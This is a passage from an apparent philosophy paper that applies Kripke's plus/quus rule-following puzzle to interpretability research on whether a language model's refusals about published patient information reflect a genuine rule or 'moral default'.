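The last objection comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All her past answers fit both rules, so the sceptic asks what fact about her makes 125, rather than 5, the right answer to 68 + 57, given what she meant.

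Her dispositions don't seem to help. They are finite too, because some numbers are too long for her to read in a lifetime. She is also disposed to make mistakes, and we can't identify them from a description of what she would say.

The sceptic can ask whether a language model follows the rule "a patient's published information needs no protection" or the rule "a patient's published information needs no protection unless it appears in 57 or more books". Every test so far fits both. The researcher can run the test with 57 books, since a model's weights determine its probabilities for any message it can take in. But the sceptic can then invent another rule that differs only on cases she hasn't tried. And if the model does refuse at 57 books, she can't tell from the weights whether it has misapplied the ordinary rule or correctly applied the strange one. Kripke similarly argues that what counts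 as a machine breaking down depends on what its designer intended, and no designer wrote a rule about memoirs into the model's weights.

Some philosophers, including David Lewis, reply that addition is a more natural candidate than quus, which helps make it what the person meant. A researcher can likewise argue that the rule with 57 books is the less natural candidate, particularly if she finds no component that responds to the number of books. She has stronger grounds for choosing between explanations here than in the XOR network, where competing explanations could be equally simple. A determined sceptic will reinterpret the components as well, and Lewis's reply then has to rest on naturalness because no further experiment can support it.

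The four designs are claims about causes, so we can assess them without answering the sceptic. Whether removing a signal lowers the refusal log-odds by 3.1 doesn't depend on which rule, if any, the model is following. Geiger and colleagues similarly tie computational explanation to prediction and generalisation, and a design can gain support by correctly predicting how the model will respond to new messages and interventions.

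The researcher can't tell from the mechanism alone which answers are errors by the model's own standard. She can call a refusal an error by the standard of medical ethics or of the developer's policy, but both standards come from outside the mechanism. If having a moral default requires following a rule in a sense that determines what would count as a mistake, her experiments cannot show that a model has one. A complete record of a doctor's brain could not show that the doctor has one either, so the objection gives no reason to think that the doctor follows a rule and the model does not.
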